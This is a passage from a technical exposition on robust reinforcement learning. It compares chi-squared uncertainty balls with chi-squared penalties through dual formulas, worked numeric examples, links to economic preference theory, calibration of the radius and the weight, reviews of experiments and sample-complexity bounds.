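E[wV] + λE[(w−1)²] = E[V] − Var[V]/(4λ) + λ·E[ ( w − 1 + (V−E[V])/(2λ) )² ].

The last term is never negative, and the adversary makes it zero by choosing

P(s′) = P0(s′) · ( 1 − (V(s′) − E[V]) / (2λ) ).

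The penalised worst case is therefore E[V] − Var[V]/(4λ). In the 10-or-0 example from the previous section, the mean and variance are both 9. At λ = 3, the adversary multiplies the probability of the bad outcome by 1 + 9/6 = 2.5, raising it from 0.1 to 0.25. The penalised worst case is 9 − 9/12 = 8.25.

These probabilities are all non-negative as long as 2λ is at least max V − E[V], where the maximum runs over next states that the nominal model can produce. For smaller λ, the formula again needs a clipping level α, and the best α again gives the exact value:

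penalised worst case = max over α of { E[[V]_α] − Var[[V]_α]/(4λ) }.

Tang, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, state the dual in this form. An equivalent version, which Yang and colleagues use, is

max over η of { η − λ − E[(η−V)₊²]/(4λ) }.

Unlike the dual for the ball, the dual for the penalty has no square root around the expectation, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of its objective at any fixed η.

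The best α solves the equation E[(α−V)₊] = 2λ, or equals the highest value if the solution lies above that. Because the left-hand side is piecewise linear in α, an exact update needs only a sorted list of next states and one linear equation, whereas the ball required a quadratic equation. In the earlier example, the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 1 and α between 5 and 10, the equation is 0.1α + 0.8(α−5) = 2, which gives α ≈ 6.67. The adversary removes the best outcome and gives probability 2/3 to the middle one and 1/3 to the worst, so the penalised value is 4. Without the cap, the formula gives 3.75 by assigning the best outcome an invalid probability of −0.15.

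Tang and colleagues give the corresponding formulas for two other divergences. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the worst case is −λ·log E[e^(−V/λ)]. With a total variation penalty, it is the nominal mean after capping every value at λ plus the lowest value in the state space. In the 10-or-0 example at λ = 3, the Kullback–Leibler formula gives about 6.07 and the total variation formula gives 2.7 (if no state is worth less than 0), compared with 8.25 for chi-squared. A weight chosen for one divergence is therefore little help in choosing the weight for another.

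### Between the nominal value and the worst next state

As the penalty weight λ grows, the term Var[V]/(4λ) goes to zero and the penalised value approaches the nominal value. Yang and colleagues computed both values on a ten-state chain with γ = 0.9, for seven weights between 0.5 and 10, and the gap between them shrank as λ increased.

When λ is small enough, the adversary moves all the probability to the worst next state. If that state has nominal probability p and is worth g less than the next-worst one, this happens once λ is at most pg/2, and the penalised value is then the worst value plus λ(1−p)/p. In the 10-or-0 example, the threshold is λ = 0.5. Below it, the penalised value is 9λ, which reaches 0 only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

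The worst next state here is the worst one the nominal model can produce. At any positive weight, the penalty is infinite for a model that gives probability to any other state, so replacing the ball with a penalty does not help with the deterministic simulators described earlier.

### The radius implied by a weight

Lagrange duality connects the two forms. For any λ and any model P in the ball, λχ² is at most λσ, so the expected value under P is at least the penalised worst case minus λσ. Every λ thus gives a lower bound on the constrained worst case, and the best one is exact:

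constrained worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of { penalised worst case at λ − λσ }.

While no cap is active, the expression to maximise is E[V] − Var[V]/(4λ) − λσ. The best weight is

λ = √( Var[V] / (4σ) ),

and putting it back gives the familiar E[V] − √(σ·Var[V]). At this weight the two deductions are equal, each ½√(σ·Var[V]). The penalised value therefore shows exactly half the loss of the constrained value, although the adversary makes the same choice in both. The reason is that the penalised value adds the adversary's payment back to the agent's return. In the example with σ = 0.25, the weight is λ = 3. The adversary raises the bad outcome to 0.25 in both forms, but the constrained value is 7.5 and the penalised value is 8.25.

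The penalised value is 7.5 when λ falls to 1.5. The adversary then raises the probability of the bad outcome to 0.4, so the expected value under its model is 6, and the penalty adds the other 1.5.

Read in the other direction, a fixed λ gives an implied radius, the divergence that the adversary chooses to pay for:

implied radius = Var[V] / (4λ²),

with the capped values in place of V when a cap is active. The variance differs between state-action pairs, so one λ corresponds to many radii. The table shows what happens when an action leads to a state worth 10 or 0 and only the nominal probability of the bad outcome varies.

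| Nominal probability of the bad outcome | Worst case, σ = 0.25 | Worst case, λ = 3 | Implied radius at λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0265 | 0.0275 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The penalised adversary is stronger than the ball's adversary when the outcome is an even bet, and much weaker when the bad outcome is rare. In the ball, the adversary can multiply the probability p of a rare event by a factor that grows like √(σ/p). Under the penalty, the factor for a next state s′ is at most 1 + (E[V] − V(s′))/(2λ), so it depends on how bad the state is and hardly at all on how rare it is. At λ = 3, no outcome in the table becomes more than 2.67 times as likely, but a state worth 1,000 less than the average could become about 168 times as likely. A penalty therefore protects against rare events only if their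 values are far below the average relative to λ.

λ has the same units as the return, while σ has no units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the same σ describes the same ball, but λ must also increase tenfold to leave the adversary's choice of distribution unchanged.

Tang and colleagues give a general upper bound on the implied radius. The adversary can keep the nominal model and incur no penalty, so any penalty it does incur is at most the resulting drop in expected value. Its divergence is therefore at most the highest next-state value divided by λ. For values between 0 and 10 and λ = 3, this bound is 3.3. The actual maximum for the chi-squared penalty is 0.69, which the even bet in the table attains.

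### How far the two forms are equivalent

Yang and colleagues prove that the constrained and penalised problems can be matched for any f-divergence. Given an initial distribution μ over states, for every radius there is a weight, and for every weight there is a radius, such that the best constrained and best penalised values, averaged over μ, are equal. The proof assumes that every next state has positive nominal probability. As the radius grows, the constrained value falls continuously from the nominal value to the value obtained when the next state is always the worst one. As the weight grows, the penalised value rises continuously from that worst-case value to the nominal value. The match then follows from the intermediate value theorem.

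The theorem requires a positive weight λ, but no positive weight reproduces the constrained worst case when the radius σ is large. In the 10-or-0 example, the constrained worst case is 0 for every σ of 9 or more, while the penalised one is positive for every λ above 0. Only λ = 0 matches, so the theorem must either allow that value or limit σ.

A larger limitation is that the ball and the penalty can give the same optimal value but different optimal policies. For example, with σ = 0.25, suppose an agent makes a single choice between the 10-or-0 action and an action B that leads to a state worth 8.8 or 6.8 with equal probability. B has mean 7.8 and variance 1. Under the ball, the 10-or-0 action is worth 7.5 and B is worth 7.3, so the agent takes the 10-or-0 action. The penalised problem has the same optimal value only at λ ≈ 0.83, where B is worth 7.5 and the 10-or-0 action is worth 6.3, so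 the agent takes B. Weights above about 1.67 restore the original choice but give a value above 7.65, so no weight reproduces both the value and the choice.

With more than one state, a single penalty weight λ may not reproduce even the choices made under the ball. Suppose that in one state the agent can take the 10-or-0 action or a guaranteed 7.6, and in another it can take an even bet between 10 and 0 or a guaranteed 2.4. Under the ball with σ = 0.25, the risky actions are worth 7.5 and 2.5, so the agent should take the guaranteed 7.6 in the first state and the bet in the second. The penalised agent takes the guaranteed 7.6 only if λ is below about 1.61, and takes the even bet only if λ is above 2.4.

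Later papers state the result more broadly. Panaganti and colleagues describe the penalised problem as an "equivalent alternative form" of the constrained one, and cite the theorem for an inverse relation between radius and weight. Tang and colleagues write that the two robust value functions are equivalent if the regulariser is properly chosen. But the theorem gives one matching number for one initial distribution, and the relation is inverse only in that a larger radius goes with a smaller weight. Yang and colleagues compare λ to 1/σ in bounds on sample size, but in the formulas above the matching λ is proportional to 1/√σ, so halving the weight corresponds to quadrupling the radius.

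In practice the difference may often be small. Tang and colleagues compared versions of the two forms with linear features, which a later section covers, on a simulated linear problem and on the problem of when to exercise an American put option. They reported equivalent policies after tuning the weight. The counterexamples above show that tuning cannot always succeed, but they rely on decisions whose values are close under the ball.

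To reproduce the ball exactly, an algorithm would need to choose a separate weight for every state-action pair, based on the variance at that pair, and subtract λσ each time. This would amount to solving the constrained problem in its dual form.

### A guarantee for every model

The penalised value has an advantage of its own, which follows directly from the definition. The value is a minimum over all models, so it is no larger than the total under any particular model P. Moving the penalty to the other side gives

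return of π under P ≥ V_λ^π(s) − λ · E_P[ Σ γ^(t+1) · χ²(P‖P0) ],

where the expectation follows the policy in the environment P. The bound holds for every P, with no radius to stay inside, and weakens in proportion to how far P is from the nominal model along the states that the policy visits.

The table compares this with the guarantee from a ball for the 10-or-0 action. It leaves out discounting and uses σ = 0.25 and λ = 3, values at which the adversary makes the same choice in both cases.

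| True probability of the bad outcome | Actual expected value | Guarantee from the ball | Guarantee from the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.92 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | none | 5.25 |

At the matching weight, the penalised guarantee is at least as good as the ball's for every model inside the ball, and it also holds for models outside. A user can evaluate the same policy at several weights and keep the best bound for each model. At λ = 1.5, the bound for a true probability of 0.4 is 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, which equals the policy's true value.

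Over a long horizon the deductions add up. If the true model has divergence 0.01 at every state-action pair, then at λ = 3 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 2.97 below the penalised value. If the divergence is 0.01 in only about one visited transition in a hundred, the deduction is about 0.03. The ball's guarantee is the same in both cases. If the true model allows even one transition that the nominal model rules out, and the policy can reach it, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

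The inequality also leads to the hard constraint that one λ does match exactly. Suppose the adversary has a single budget D for the expected discounted divergence over the whole trajectory, to spend in whichever states it likes. The lowest return it can force on a policy is then

max over λ ≥ 0 of { V_λ^π(s) − λD }.

The equality holds because the adversary's problem is convex in the expected discounted number of times each transition occurs. The problem is an exception to the rule that problems without rectangularity are hard. The adversary uses more of its budget at pairs where the next-state values vary most, as the implied radii in the earlier table show. The best λ depends on the budget and the starting state.

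### Constraint and multiplier preferences in economics

Economists encountered the same pair of problems when they modelled people who distrust their own forecasts. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) describe a decision maker who fears that the data come from a perturbed version of an approximating model. They use relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) to limit the perturbation, and they relate several games against an adversary to Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min expected utility theory.

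*Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, a set of slides by Hansen and Sargent (2016), compares the two versions. A decision maker with constraint preferences fixes a limit on discounted relative entropy, and so considers the same set of models for every consumption plan. One with multiplier preferences instead fixes a penalty weight on relative entropy. Lagrange multipliers connect the two, but the multiplier that matches a given limit depends on the plan, just as the matching λ above depends on the variance of the next-state values. The limit in constraint preferences applies to the entire path, so its counterpart here is the single budget D rather than a ball at each state-action pair.

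QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* describes both preferences as an aversion to not knowing the probabilities, separate from the dislike of risk when the probabilities are known.

The chi-squared penalty most closely resembles the mean-variance rule for investors, which values a gamble at its mean minus θ/2 times its variance, where θ measures risk aversion. This equals the uncapped penalised value with λ = 1/(2θ). A well-known defect of the rule is that it can rank a gamble below another that pays less in every outcome. At λ = 0.2, the 10-or-0 gamble scores 9 − 11.25 = −2.25, below a certain payment of 0, although it never pays less than 0.

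*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) repairs the defect. Its preferences agree with mean-variance wherever mean-variance ranks gambles sensibly, and elsewhere use the closest valuation that never ranks less above more. The value of a gamble is the minimum, over all probability distributions, of its expected value plus 1/(2θ) times the relative Gini concentration index, which is another name for the chi-squared divergence. This valuation is the capped dual, and at λ = 0.2 it values the gamble at 1.8. The cap that keeps probabilities from becoming negative therefore also keeps an agent from preferring less to more. The version of the dual with (η−V)₊² can also be read as a quadratic utility that stops rising once the payoff reaches η. *On the Computation of Optimal Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolios* (2012) uses this link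 to simplify the calculation of the best portfolio.

A reinforcement learning agent applies this valuation one step at a time, to the value of the next state, and not to its total return. While no cap is active, unrolling the Bellman equation for a fixed policy gives

V_λ^π(s) = nominal value − (1/(4λ)) · E[ Σ γ^(t+1) · Var[V_λ^π] ],

where each variance is that of the next state's value and the expectation follows the nominal model. In the variance of the total discounted return, the corresponding weights are γ^(2(t+1)). The agent is thus more averse to distant uncertainty than an investor who applies a mean-variance rule to the whole return at once.

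Zhang and colleagues prove that the step-by-step connection holds for all convex risk measures, a class of rules for scoring risky payoffs. Each measure has a matching penalty for which the risk-sensitive problem and the penalised robust problem have the same value function. Their main example pairs the Kullback–Leibler penalty with entropic risk, which scores a payoff using the average of its exponential.

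### Penalties on the policy

In much of reinforcement learning, "regularised MDP" instead means an MDP whose objective subtracts a convex function of the policy's action probabilities at each state, for example to reward randomness and encourage exploration. The transition model is fixed rather than chosen by an adversary.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) show in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that this kind of regularisation provides robustness, but only against uncertain rewards. Uncertain transitions require a second term that depends on the value function, hence "twice regularised". With both terms, an algorithm can compute the robust value for suitable balls using only the nominal model. The deduction √(σ·Var[V]) from the previous section is a term of this second kind, and so is Var[V]/(4λ). Both deductions need the cap, however. The fast method that Ho and colleagues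 criticised for allowing negative "probabilities" comes from the 2021 conference version of Derman and colleagues' paper.

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 9 for certain and the other is the 10-or-0 action, whose mean is also 9. A policy regulariser that rewards randomness makes the agent choose each half the time. Under the chi-squared penalty at λ = 3 instead, the certain action is worth 9 and the other 8.25, so the agent always chooses the certain one.

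## How do the radius and the weight trade robustness against conservatism?

Compared with the policy that is optimal for the nominal model, a robust policy loses return in that model but gains return when each policy is evaluated in its own worst model in the ball. The loss is its conservatism, and the gain is its benefit.

### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose an agent can choose between the earlier risky action, which yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and a safe action that always yields 8. The risky action has nominal value 9, so a non-robust agent chooses it. With a ball of radius σ, its worst-case value is 9 − 3√σ, which falls below 8 when σ exceeds 1/9.

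| σ | Worst case of the risky action | Robust choice | Nominal return lost | Worst-case return gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.70 | risky | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 8.05 | risky | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 7.96 | safe | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 7.50 | safe | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6.00 | safe | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | safe | 1 | 5.00 |

As soon as the threshold is exceeded, the agent loses one unit of nominal return, while its worst-case return improves by 0.04 just above the threshold. The safe action is better only if the true probability of the bad outcome is above 0.2, twice its nominal value.

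Suppose the user thinks there is a 75% chance that this probability is 0.1 and a 25% chance that it is 0.25. The average is 0.1375, so the risky action is worth 8.625 in expectation. An agent with σ = 0.25 still chooses the safe action, which is worth 8. It gives up 0.625 on average to avoid the 25% chance that the risky action is worth only 7.5.

The benefit of robustness can also be very large. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Panaganti and Kalathil (2021) construct a problem whose uncertainty set contains only two models. The best policy for the nominal model has a lower worst-case return than the robust policy, by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ). This is the largest possible order for a gap between two policies, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the two models were chosen to produce this gap, the example doesn't show how large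 the benefit is for a typical chi-squared ball.

With a penalty instead of a ball, the risky action is worth 9 − 9/(4λ), and the agent switches to the safe action when λ falls below 2.25. The Lagrange multiplier for a ball of radius σ = 1/9 is 4.5. With λ = 4.5, the risky action is worth 8.5, so the penalised agent still chooses it. In both cases, the adversary raises the bad outcome's probability to 0.2, but the penalised value also includes a penalty term of 0.5. The penalised agent switches only when λ is low enough for the adversary to raise that probability to 0.3, which corresponds to σ = 4/9, four times the radius at which the agent with the ball switches.

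Converting σ into λ with the multiplier formula therefore gives a less conservative agent than the ball does. When the choice is between a gamble and a certain payment, halving the multiplier makes both agents switch from one option to the other at the same point, as long as no cap is active.

### A little robustness costs little

The jump in the table comes from having only two actions. If the agent can adjust its decision smoothly, the nominal loss starts out very small.

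Suppose the agent chooses a stake x on a fair coin. Each unit staked returns 2 or 0, and staking x costs x²/2. The nominal expected reward is x − x²/2, which has a maximum of 0.5 at x = 1. The standard deviation of the reward is x, so the worst-case expected reward over the chi-squared ball of radius σ is x(1−√σ) − x²/2, and the best robust stake is 1 − √σ. This stake lowers the nominal expected reward by σ/2 and the standard deviation by a fraction √σ. At σ = 0.01, the agent stakes 0.9, loses 1% of its nominal reward and reduces the variance by 19%.

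Variance matters here because it determines how much the reward changes when the probabilities do. The worst-case reward improves much less. At σ = 0.01 it rises from 0.400 to 0.405, and this gain of 0.005 equals the agent's loss in the nominal model. The smaller stake has a larger advantage if the coin is worse than the ball allows. With a 40% chance of heads, the full stake earns 0.3 and the robust one 0.315.

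Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that this pattern is general for one-off decisions with a smooth, strictly concave reward and independent data. In their penalised problem, mean reward falls by order 1/λ² and variance by order 1/λ. Sampling noise from n data points adds a term of order 1/(nλ), which can have either sign. A robust decision can therefore earn a slightly higher mean on new data than the ordinary one, but this advantage disappears as the data grow.

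Their examples use a relative-entropy penalty. In a logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset, λ = 5 raised the mean log-likelihood by 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%, according to bootstrap estimates. In a portfolio of ten assets, λ = 1/3 reduced the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and its mean by only 0.07%.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, study a chi-squared ball whose radius σ is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. They prove that the worst-case average loss equals the ordinary average plus √(σ·Var), with high probability once n is large enough relative to the spread of the losses. They also show that the robust solution comes close to the best trade between mean and standard deviation. In one example, its error shrinks like log n/n, while the error of ordinary averaging shrinks like 1/√n.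 In problems where ordinary estimation is already efficient, however, the robust solution has a small bias.

These theorems don't extend directly to finite Markov decision processes, where a small enough σ leaves the policy unchanged because the best action in each state remains the best. A larger σ changes the policy in jumps. With thousands of states, the jumps happen at different radii, so the return may well decline smoothly, but neither paper establishes this.

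### A radius for estimation error

A radius can cover the error from estimating the nominal model with a finite sample. If the true distribution has k possible next states, all reasonably common, then n times the chi-squared divergence between the true distribution and the observed frequencies approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. To cover the true distribution with 95% probability, we therefore set

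σ = (95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom) / n.

For 10 next states the quantile is 16.9, so 1,000 samples give σ ≈ 0.017. At this radius the risky action is worth about 8.61, and the agent chooses it. With 100 samples, σ is 0.169, the risky action is worth 7.77, and the agent chooses the safe one. The agent needs at least 153 samples to choose the risky action.

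If the same gamble has only two next states, the quantile is 3.84 and 35 samples are enough. The extra caution comes entirely from how finely the designer has divided the outcomes into states.

The reason is that the ball is sized to contain the whole true distribution, while the agent only needs to know the average value of the next state. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) makes this objection in a Bayesian setting. The set only has to give a valid lower bound for the value function that the algorithm computes, whereas a confidence region gives one for every value function and every policy. For a value function fixed in advance, setting σ = 1.645²/n makes the worst case E[V] − √(σ·Var[V]) equal to the usual one-sided 95% confidence bound on a mean. This radius is 0.0027 at 1,000 samples, a sixth of the radius above, and it doesn't depend on the number of next states. In practice the algorithm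 computes the value function from the same samples, so a rigorous guarantee needs a somewhat larger radius.

Covering every state-action pair at once requires a larger radius. With 1,000 pairs and 10 next states each, a simple union bound requires a confidence level of 99.995% at each pair. The quantile is then about 35, which doubles the radius to 0.035. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes regions built this way, separately for each pair, as impractical when there are many states and actions.

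Gotoh and colleagues found that standard confidence levels were far too cautious in their portfolio example, which had 50 months of data for ten assets. A bootstrap suggested penalty weights between about 0.2 and 0.5. Confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to weights of 0.016 to 0.018, which make the adversary more than ten times as strong. In three later test periods, the portfolios based on those confidence levels had low variance but substantially lower expected utility. The sets used relative entropy, but chi-squared sets have the same problem, since a confidence level does not depend on what the decision is worth.

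### Why a rectangular set adds to the caution

Rectangularity lets the adversary use its full budget at every state-action pair, whereas estimation errors at different pairs are largely independent and many of them cancel.

Suppose an episode passes through 100 different states, each with its own 10-or-0 gamble, and the payoffs add up. The agent estimates each gamble from n separate samples, so the estimated total has a standard error of 30/√n. A ball with the 95% radius for two outcomes, 3.84/n, subtracts 5.88/√n at each state and 588/√n in total. The robust value is almost 20 standard errors below the estimate, even though each ball has the usual 95% level.

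Changes in the environment often have a common cause, such as a more slippery floor, so they can add up across states in a way that estimation errors don't. The rectangular adversary can still make changes that a common cause can't. On the Frozen Lake grid, for example, if slips to the left and to the right each have nominal probability 0.3 and σ is 0.35, the adversary can raise either one to 0.57. It raises the probability of slipping toward whichever side has a hole, which no real floor does.

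Tang and colleagues link the transitions of different state-action pairs through shared factors to reduce this kind of over-caution. The adversary perturbs only the factors, so pairs that rely on the same factor change together. The shared budget per state described earlier is a milder remedy, because the adversary still treats every state separately.

### A radius for a changed environment

A radius that accounts for estimation error should shrink to zero as the data grow. More data doesn't help with a real difference between the deployment environment and the one that produced the data, so a radius for that difference should stay constant. Huang and colleagues accordingly treat their radius as a parameter of the model and don't claim that the ball around the empirical distribution covers the nominal one. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* also analyses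 a constant radius, and leaves open the statistical behaviour of one that shrinks with the sample size.

Variation in logged data is one source of evidence for choosing the radius. If the nominal slip probability is 0.1 and daily logs show values between 0.06 and 0.16, the largest chi-squared divergence from the nominal model is 0.06²/0.09 = 0.04. Part of this is sampling noise. The observed frequency of a two-outcome event over m observations has an expected divergence of about 1/m from the true distribution, so with 100 observations a day, noise contributes about 0.01.

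A radius that covers both estimation error and real change can be found by adding the square roots of their separate radii and squaring the sum, since √χ² behaves approximately like a distance when the divergences are small. Radii of 0.017 and 0.04 combine to about 0.11, which is almost enough to make the agent in the example play safe.

Logs only record changes that have already happened. To prepare for other changes, a designer can train policies at several radii and test each in simulators with deliberately altered parameters. The choice will be biased towards the alterations the designer thought to test, so it makes sense to reserve some for a final check.

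A third approach, the satisficing method described by Gotoh and colleagues, is to name a target return and pick the strongest robustness whose worst-case value still reaches it. The risky action meets a target of 8.5 up to σ = 1/36. The user doesn't need to judge what size of divergence is plausible, but the resulting radius reflects how much return there is to spare, not how far the environment is likely to change.

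### Choosing the penalty weight

No single λ corresponds to a confidence level, because the radius implied by λ differs between state-action pairs even if they all have the same number of samples. A user can still choose λ from a target radius by putting a typical variance of next-state values into the multiplier formula, but λ will match that radius well only at pairs whose variance is close to the typical value.

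It may be easier to think of λ as setting an exchange rate between expected value and variance. The penalised agent will give up one unit of expected value to remove 4λ units of next-state variance. At λ = 2.25 that is 9 units, which is exactly the exchange between the risky and safe actions. A designer who can say which of two gambles the agent ought to prefer can solve for λ, and can check a few such pairs to see whether one weight fits them all.

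Because λ has the same units as the return, its effect also depends on the horizon. If a longer horizon makes the differences between next-state values ten times as large, the same λ permits a divergence a hundred times as large, unless a cap limits it. So a λ tuned on a short task can make the agent extremely cautious on a long one.

Gotoh and colleagues propose a calibration procedure that needs no radius:

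1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original data, with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on it for every λ on a grid.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each solution's reward on the original data.
4. Repeat many times, average, and plot the mean against the variance.

The user then picks the weight beyond which further reductions in variance start to lower mean reward substantially. Choosing by mean reward alone is a mistake, since in the portfolio example it gives no robustness. In simulations of an inventory problem with 10, 30 and 50 data points, the bootstrap curve was closer to the true out-of-sample curve when there was more data.

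This procedure measures only sensitivity to sampling, so it can't detect a change in the environment, and its theory covers only one-off decisions. A reinforcement learning version would resample transitions and solve a robust problem for each weight and each resample. The theorems above don't show that the mean-variance curve would keep its shape in that setting.

### What the experiments varied

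The published tests mostly confirm that robust policies lose less performance when the environment worsens. Few measure how the trade-off changes with the radius, and the sweeps described below use distances other than chi-squared.

Panaganti and Kalathil tested a chi-squared version on the Gambler's Problem, with a goal of 100 dollars. They trained with a 0.6 chance of heads and radius σ = 0.2, then played 1,000 games at each of several lower chances. The ordinary policy's win rate dropped sharply as the chance of heads fell, while the robust policy did consistently better. Xu and colleagues tested chi-squared and three other uncertainty sets, also with radius 0.2, on a version with a 50-dollar goal and at most 50 bets.

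The trade-off is easy to calculate in the Gambler's Problem. The adversary always makes the chance of heads as low as it can, so the robust problem is the ordinary problem with a coin less likely to land heads. At σ = 0.2, a nominal chance of 0.6 becomes 0.38. Betting a dollar at a time is optimal when the odds favour the gambler, and staking everything at once is optimal otherwise. The table shows the win rates for a gambler who starts with 25 dollars, needs 50 and has no limit on the number of bets.

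| True chance of heads | One dollar at a time | Everything at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | over 0.999 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.993 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | under 0.001 | 0.40 |

The robust gambler loses almost 40 percentage points if the coin is as good as expected, and gains almost as much if the chance of heads is 0.4. The switch happens at σ = 0.1²/0.24 ≈ 0.042, above which the worst coin in the ball has a chance of heads below one half. Both papers use a radius of 0.2, almost five times that threshold, and raising it further changes nothing.

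Xu and colleagues explain their results in the same way. Policies were robust when the set contained coins with less than an even chance of heads, but not when the nominal coin was much better than even. At a nominal chance of 0.7, the four sets gave different policies. The chi-squared ball of radius 0.2 reaches down to 0.495, barely below 0.5, whereas a Kullback–Leibler ball of the same radius reaches 0.39.

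The sweep over radii uses the Wasserstein set, with radii from 0.05 to 0.3 and 1,000 samples per state-action pair. The smallest radii gave nearly the same win rates as no robustness, and larger ones gave better win rates when the chance of heads was 0.5 or lower. A second plot includes the chi-squared set at radii from 0.1 to 0.4, but it shows the error from learning with 100 samples rather than conservatism.

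Panaganti and Kalathil's other environment was an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake. In their nominal model, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.4, and they used σ = 0.35. In the test environments, they lowered this probability to 0.2 and sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. The robust policy again consistently outperformed the ordinary one.

The lower probability by itself keeps the transition model inside the ball. If the remaining probability splits evenly between the two sides, the divergence is about 0.17. But a random action can also move the agent backwards, which has zero probability under the nominal model, so the full test environment lies outside every chi-squared ball around that model. The test does show an advantage, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't explain it.

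On the same grid, they swept the total variation radius from 0.1 to 1.6 and played 1,000 games at each of several random-action rates between 0.1 and 0.5. The policy with a radius of 1.2 won the most games at every rate. By their definition, total variation can't exceed 1, so at 1.2 the adversary could choose any distribution and every policy would look equally bad. The sweep probably left out the factor of ½ in that definition, which would make the best radius 0.6. They mention tuning the radius only as a possibility and don't repeat the sweep for chi-squared.

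Tang and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ and the radius in the two tests mentioned earlier. The simulated linear problem has five states, 16 actions and three steps per episode, with 100 trajectories collected by a random policy. The non-robust method did better when the test environment was close to the nominal one and worse after a large shift, and smaller values of λ gave more robust policies. In one fixed target environment, varying λ in their method gave about the same range of average rewards as varying the radius in a total variation method, but increasing λ and increasing the radius had opposite effects.

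The put option runs over 20 steps, and the price rises or falls by 2% at each step with equal nominal probability. The penalised method was faster on this problem than the methods that use a ball. The paper names total variation and Kullback–Leibler methods as the comparisons in these experiments and attributes the speed to the closed forms for those two penalties. It also derives a chi-squared algorithm, but its description of the experiments doesn't mention a chi-squared run.

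Tests from 2025 and 2026 do not close the gap. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning* (2025) evaluates a chi-squared method on a small cliff-walking grid, where the adversary can raise the slip probability to about 0.195, which is consistent with a nominal slip probability of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1. The test measures accuracy by comparing the learned values with an exact robust solution.

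Lu and colleagues include chi-squared in a 2026 experiment with 20 states and 30 actions, and set the radius to half the maximum their theory allows. By their construction, this radius is about 0.003 in the notation used here, so the adversary can shift even a probability of one half by less than 0.03. The total variation adversary in the same experiment can shift it by 0.1.

Other recent work used divergences other than chi-squared. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which studies robust learning with a cost constraint, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it found this divergence easier to evaluate and less sensitive to hyperparameters. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) used a total variation radius of 1/3 in its robustness test.

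## How many simulator samples does a near-optimal robust policy need?

The calculations so far mostly take the nominal model as known, but a learner who has only samples from that model also makes estimation errors. The simplest setting for measuring the effect of these errors gives the learner a simulator, also called a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner therefore doesn't have to explore. It runs the robust value iteration described earlier with N draws from every state-action pair, or NSA draws in total for S states and A actions.

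The goal is to find, with high probability (such as 95%), a policy whose suboptimality gap is at most ε at every state. The gap is the optimal robust value minus the policy's robust value, both computed over the ball around the true nominal model, not the estimated one. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 1/(1−γ) = 100, so ε = 1 is 1% of it.

An upper bound is a number of draws with which some algorithm reaches the target on every problem, and a lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails on at least one problem. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the two match at SA/((1−γ)³ε²) apart from constants and logarithms, which the bounds below also leave out. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is a million draws per state-action pair.

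### Upper bounds for the chi-squared ball

| Source | Total draws sufficient for a gap of ε |
| --- | --- |
| Panaganti and Kalathil (2021) | S²A(1+σ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) | S²A(1+σ)² / ((√(1+σ)−1)²(1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Xu and colleagues (2023), finite horizon H | SA(1+σ)²H⁵ / ((√(1+σ)−1)²ε²) |
| Shi and colleagues (2023) | SA(1+σ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
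| *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1−γ)) |

Converting a discounted bound to a finite horizon means replacing 1/(1−γ) with H, then multiplying by another H because the nominal model may differ at each of the H steps. The H⁵ in the finite-horizon bound therefore corresponds to 1/(1−γ)⁴ in the discounted bounds.

Two of the bounds contain the factor (1+σ)²/(√(1+σ)−1)², which is about 112 at σ = 0.25 and about 41,000 at σ = 0.01, and grows without limit as σ goes to zero. This growth is a weakness of the proofs, because a ball of radius zero contains only the nominal model, so the true sample requirement must approach that of ordinary reinforcement learning as σ shrinks.

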